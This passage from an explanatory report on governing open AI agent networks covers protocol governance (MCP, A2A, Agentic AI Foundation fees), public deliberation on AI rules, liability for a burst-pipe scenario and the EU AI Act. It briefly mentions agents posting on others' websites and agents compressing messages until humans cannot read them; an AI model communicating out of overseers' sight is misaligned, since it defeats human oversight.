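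Agent networks could copy some parts of this more easily than others. Two computers with the same address cause immediate trouble, so almost everyone accepts a single system for allocating addresses. Agents have no such reason to share a registry, and at least 15 registries already exist. The United States government also backed the internet's authorities, holding a contract over the central lists of names and addresses until 2016.

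An equivalent of FIRST looks easier, because incident teams can share warnings without having authority over each other. It would have helped when volunteers found OpenAI's agents posting on other people's websites and could not tell whom to contact. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations share such signals even where agents have no common identity system.

Komaitis warns against copying the internet's institutions directly, because a few companies control most of the computing power, money and expertise in AI. He proposes that independent institutes test models in many countries, using comparable methods. A researcher in Nairobi may notice a problem with a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses. But the institutes would need access to the models, and the companies could refuse it unless a law required them to grant it.

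### Who controls the main agent protocols

MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation set it up in December 2025. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) says this "neutral governance" will protect the protocol from control by a single vendor. That is plausible, but several large vendors could still control it together.

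Members fund the Agentic AI Foundation through fees set on a published scale. All eight platinum places are taken, at $350,000 each and $2.8 million in total, and each comes with a guaranteed seat on the governing board. Gold members pay $200,000 each and elect someone to a shared seat. A company with fewer than 100 employees pays $5,000 if it belongs to the Linux Foundation and $10,000 if it doesn't. Approved non-profits, universities and public bodies join free but have no vote. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 members, and its latest free members included Mozilla and the US standards agency NIST, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

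According to Techzine, the board handles strategy, budget and membership, while a technical committee approves new projects. Each platinum member has one representative on that committee (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). Nalley chairs the board and works at Amazon's cloud business. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings, and all members can join the working groups on subjects such as identity and security.

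When the foundation launched, a member of a web-standards mailing list wrote that it looked like a "pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that fees at similar organisations mostly pay staff. The fees may pay for salaries, but they also determine who sits on the committee that chooses which protocols the foundation adopts.

Paying members do not vote on the contents of MCP, which has its own rules. Its seats belong to individuals, who keep them if they change employer. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision and also appoint and remove the other core maintainers. In early 2026 both worked at Anthropic, which created the protocol. In April, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the promotion of one of them, Den Delimarsky, and a new core maintainer from Amazon.

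The core group has eight members, including the two leads. Changing the governance rules requires a two-thirds majority, or six votes, and the approval of a Linux Foundation company. Only the leads can propose such a change, so the other six could not bring a limit on the leads' powers to a vote even if they all wanted one. Bittensor's planned rules would similarly let two members of the Triumvirate protect each other.

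Outsiders have more influence over the protocol's technical content. Anyone can submit a proposal, but it needs a maintainer to sponsor it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). According to Model Context Protocol's *Contributor ladder*, a regular contributor can become a maintainer after six months as a recognised member, and a core maintainer after about six more. This is free but takes a lot of time, which is easier to find if an employer pays for it.

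A2A gave its seats to companies instead. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, the rules that applied before the move to the new foundation, lists eight: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon's cloud business, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Each has one vote. Decisions need half of the members present and a majority of those attending, so three companies can decide a question if only four turn up. Under these rules, the eight companies also decide whether anyone else gets a seat, because their committee must choose a permanent membership system within 18 months of the project's start, unless it picks another date.

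A small company can read, use and copy both protocols without permission, and a good technical proposal has a reasonable chance of being considered. But the small company cannot stop a change that the large companies want. It can legally make a private version of a protocol, but that version is of little use if the agents the company needs to reach don't support it.

### People who own neither tokens nor agents

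Even the smallest company in the foundation has more say than a member of the public whom an agent turns down for a flat. One way to include such people is a citizens' assembly, which invites a random sample of the public, gives them balanced information, lets them question experts and asks for their conclusions. Another is for a developer to survey people about how its models should behave. Companies and public bodies have tried both:

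| Trial | Participants | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on chatbots | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | A published account of their views |
| Anthropic and CIP's public constitution | About 1,000 | A principle on disability rights in the rules for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec | Over 1,000 living in 19 countries | Some changes adopted, others deferred or rejected |
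| Industry forum on AI agents | 503 in the United States and India | A list of priorities for agents |
| EU panel on democratic resilience | About 150 | 23 recommendations to the European Commission |

Six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, supported the forum on agents in November 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither account mentions a product that changed as a result.

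OpenAI's survey had a clearer effect. In *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive questions. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, and participants agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. Researchers turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. The rules also affect the many independently owned agents that run on OpenAI's models.

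But OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which proposals to accept. It did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they meant. Its researchers acknowledged that a partly automated process might not give the rules enough legitimacy, and that requiring people to read English had skewed the sample.

Earlier public exercises had similar limits. In Anthropic's, 1,000 people helped to draft principles for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI*. Stanford CDDRL describes a chatbot forum that surveyed people before and after they discussed the issues, so the results could at least show whether discussion changed their minds.

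Random selection partly solves the problem of low turnout in token votes, because a few hundred people can represent millions. It works only if most of those invited take part and stay to the end. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that in a national deliberation, only 271 of the 570 people in the discussion and comparison groups completed the final survey. Suppose 60% of those 271 supported a proposal. True support could be anywhere from 29%, if all 299 missing people opposed it, to 81%, if they all favoured it. The real figure is probably much closer to 60%, but the people who dropped out may think differently from those who stayed.

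Public bodies have an advantage over companies because they can turn recommendations into law. The EU citizens' panel ended on 21 November 2026 (European Commission, *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*). According to AiSeek's *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026), its proposals, some of them on technology, will inform the Commission's work. The proposals aren't binding, and it is too early to know what will come of them.

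*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a worldwide assembly independent of both AI companies and governments. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to make public deliberation part of international AI governance. Independence protects an assembly from its sponsors, but it also means nobody has promised to act on the result. A network could make that promise itself. For example, it could agree in advance to adopt a panel's recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing within 60 days. It could also let the panel delay a change until a second vote. Either would give people without tokens more say than the free members of the Agentic AI Foundation have now.

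### Agents that deliberate for people

Assemblies take days, and a network may have thousands of decisions to make. CIP imagines every citizen having an agent that represents their values in public decisions. If a state proposed to phase out petrol cars, each agent would estimate the effect on its citizen's family budget and local air. Lawmakers could then see, in more detail than a poll gives, on what conditions people would accept the plan. CIP admits that such an agent would need to know when to stop and ask its citizen, because it will misread people more often on complicated questions.

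An agent that learns what the citizen it represents thinks today may also miss what they would think after hearing the arguments. In the forum on agents, people became more willing to accept risky uses once they had discussed safeguards. An agent that only copied their earlier opinions would have voted against those uses. CIP plans to test whether models can predict how a group's views shift after deliberation, but even an accurate prediction doesn't give the person the chance to learn from the discussion.

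Agents could instead leave the vote to people and help them prepare for it, for example by explaining a proposal in plain language or finding the clause that affects them. This is slower than having agents vote, but it avoids treating an agent's guess as consent, which matters as long as agents often misjudge what the people they represent want.

### One burst pipe and five parties

Having a say in the rules doesn't compensate someone the network has already harmed. Suppose a property company uses an agent to control the heating in a block of flats. A software firm built the agent on another company's model. The agent gets the outdoor temperature from a free weather tool it found in a public registry. A volunteer known only by a username maintains the tool.

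One January night, the volunteer updates the tool and it starts reporting Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. It is −5°C outside, so the tool returns 23. The agent takes this to be 23°C and turns off the heating. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins €20,000 worth of tenants' belongings.

Several parties could have prevented this. The volunteer could have announced the change, and the registry could have removed the tool when it received three complaints that afternoon. The software firm could have made the agent reject a reading of 23°C in January. The property company could have required a person to approve turning off the heating in winter. The model's developer has the weakest connection to the damage, though a better model might have flagged the number as implausible.

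Before anyone can divide the blame, an investigator has to reconstruct what happened from several owners' logs. Reid and colleagues point out that a log entry is useful only if somebody can reliably link it to the agent that produced it. People must also be able to read it. Agents that work together for a long time may start compressing their messages for efficiency until humans can't understand them, and in an open network nobody is responsible for preventing this.

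Even perfect logs might lead only to a volunteer's username. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) write in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* that attribution may survive technically "while accountability disappears in practice". They want every action to be clearly traceable to the person or organisation that authorised it, with limits that others can check and permission that the authoriser can withdraw.

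### Who should pay

The property company is the deployer, the party that put the agent to work. It decided what the agent could control, it profits from using it, and the tenants know where to find it. Making the company pay first is therefore simplest for the victims. But a small landlord can't inspect a language model or every tool the agent might use.

The software firm can fix the problem most cheaply, since one check in its code would protect all its customers. But it can't foresee every building or tool. If it had to pay for problems with any of them, it would probably restrict the agent to tools from a few suppliers it knew.

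The registry can protect the most people, because removing one bad tool protects every agent that uses the registry. But full liability for every listed tool would be hard to combine with open entry, because a registry would have little reason to accept a volunteer's tool if one mistake could bankrupt the registry. A more limited duty to act quickly on credible complaints would keep the registry open and still cover its failure in this case.

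The division of blame matters most when one party can't pay. Suppose a court awards the tenants €20,000 and assigns 40% of the blame to the property company, 30% to the software firm, 20% to the volunteer and 10% to the registry. If each owes only its own share and nobody can find the volunteer, the tenants lose €4,000. Under joint and several liability, any of them can be made to pay the whole sum, so the tenants recover everything, but the registry could face a bill for €20,000 when its share was €2,000. This rule protects victims well and gives every identifiable party a reason to avoid anonymous ones.

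New EU product liability rules treat software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. The tenants could claim from the software firm without proving that it was careless if they showed that the agent was defective and caused the damage. The rules exempt the volunteer, who supplied free software outside any business. The firm may also be liable for the tool's error if the tool counts as a component under the firm's control, which is debatable when the agent chose the tool by itself. Claims against the property company would depend on the lease and national law, because the new rules are aimed at those who make and sell products, not those who use them.

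### Whom the EU AI Act binds

The EU AI Act sets duties for companies but doesn't specify who compensates a victim. Its duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work, so the term doesn't cover a person who uses an agent privately.

Few of the Act's duties would probably apply to the heating agent, because the most demanding ones cover only high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. If the same software firm sold an agent for screening applicants, it would have to manage the risks, document the system and design it for human oversight. An employer using the agent would have to follow the firm's instructions, assign somebody competent to supervise it and keep its logs. The firm would also need written agreements with the suppliers of its tools,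 except those who publish them under a free and open-source licence.

The Act has no category for a network. A company that sells a service under its own brand is the provider, even if strangers on a network do the work behind it. But if nobody sells the combined service, each provider and deployer is responsible for its own system, and no one is responsible for what the systems do together. Price collusion between ten properly documented agents would have to be handled under competition law.

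Models that many people train together are easier to classify. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium that develops a general-purpose model is usually its provider. The guidelines also treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Covenant-72B is well above that threshold, so Covenant AI, which coordinated the run, would probably be its provider. Pluralis-8B is below it. A run with no coordinator would be much harder to classify.

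The Act also applies to foreign providers that sell in the EU. A regulator can fine a foreign company that has a name and a bank account, but has no practical way to fine the owner of an anonymous wallet.

### Open entry with limits on what strangers can do

If a network lets people join without proving who they are, strangers could make mistakes and leave others to deal with the harm. Requiring everyone to identify themselves would give victims someone to pursue, but it would exclude people without documents and those with good reasons to stay anonymous. A network can avoid part of this conflict by asking for identification only when an action could do serious harm.

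Anyone might read public data or offer free advice without giving a name. Small paid jobs could require a deposit, while large payments, access to medical records or control of physical equipment could require an identified principal. Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation write its own policy on which unknown agents its own agent may deal with, how much may be at stake and when its agent should withdraw.

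An attacker can easily evade per-agent limits by creating extra identities. A shop that gives credit to unidentified agents should instead cap the total credit it gives them, say at $500 a day, so that it cannot lose more than that each day no matter how many identities an attacker creates. But one attacker can then use up the whole allowance and leave no credit for honest unidentified agents.

Money is also a poor guide to how much harm an action can do. The volunteer's update cost nothing to publish, but it could have switched off the heating in thousands of buildings. A registry could let anyone publish a new tool but apply stricter rules as more agents depend on it. Once a tool had 1,000 users, say, each update might need an identified maintainer or a two-day wait while others tested it. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route, with an identified person approving them.

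Participants who have identified themselves to an issuer could still use pseudonyms, and the issuer would reveal a name only if a court ordered it. Someone without documents could find a guarantor, such as a cooperative or an insurer, that agreed to pay for any harm. Victims could then seek payment from the guarantor, although guarantors might charge newcomers a lot or refuse them.

Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, the free service that helped make secure web connections almost universal. They think a standards body with government funding might be best placed to create an equivalent for agents, but none has taken this on. It would also cost more than Let's Encrypt, which uses software to check that an applicant controls a web address. An issuer for high-stakes agents would have to establish who was behind them and keep that information safe for years. If applicants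 had to pay for this, students and volunteers would be the first to drop out.
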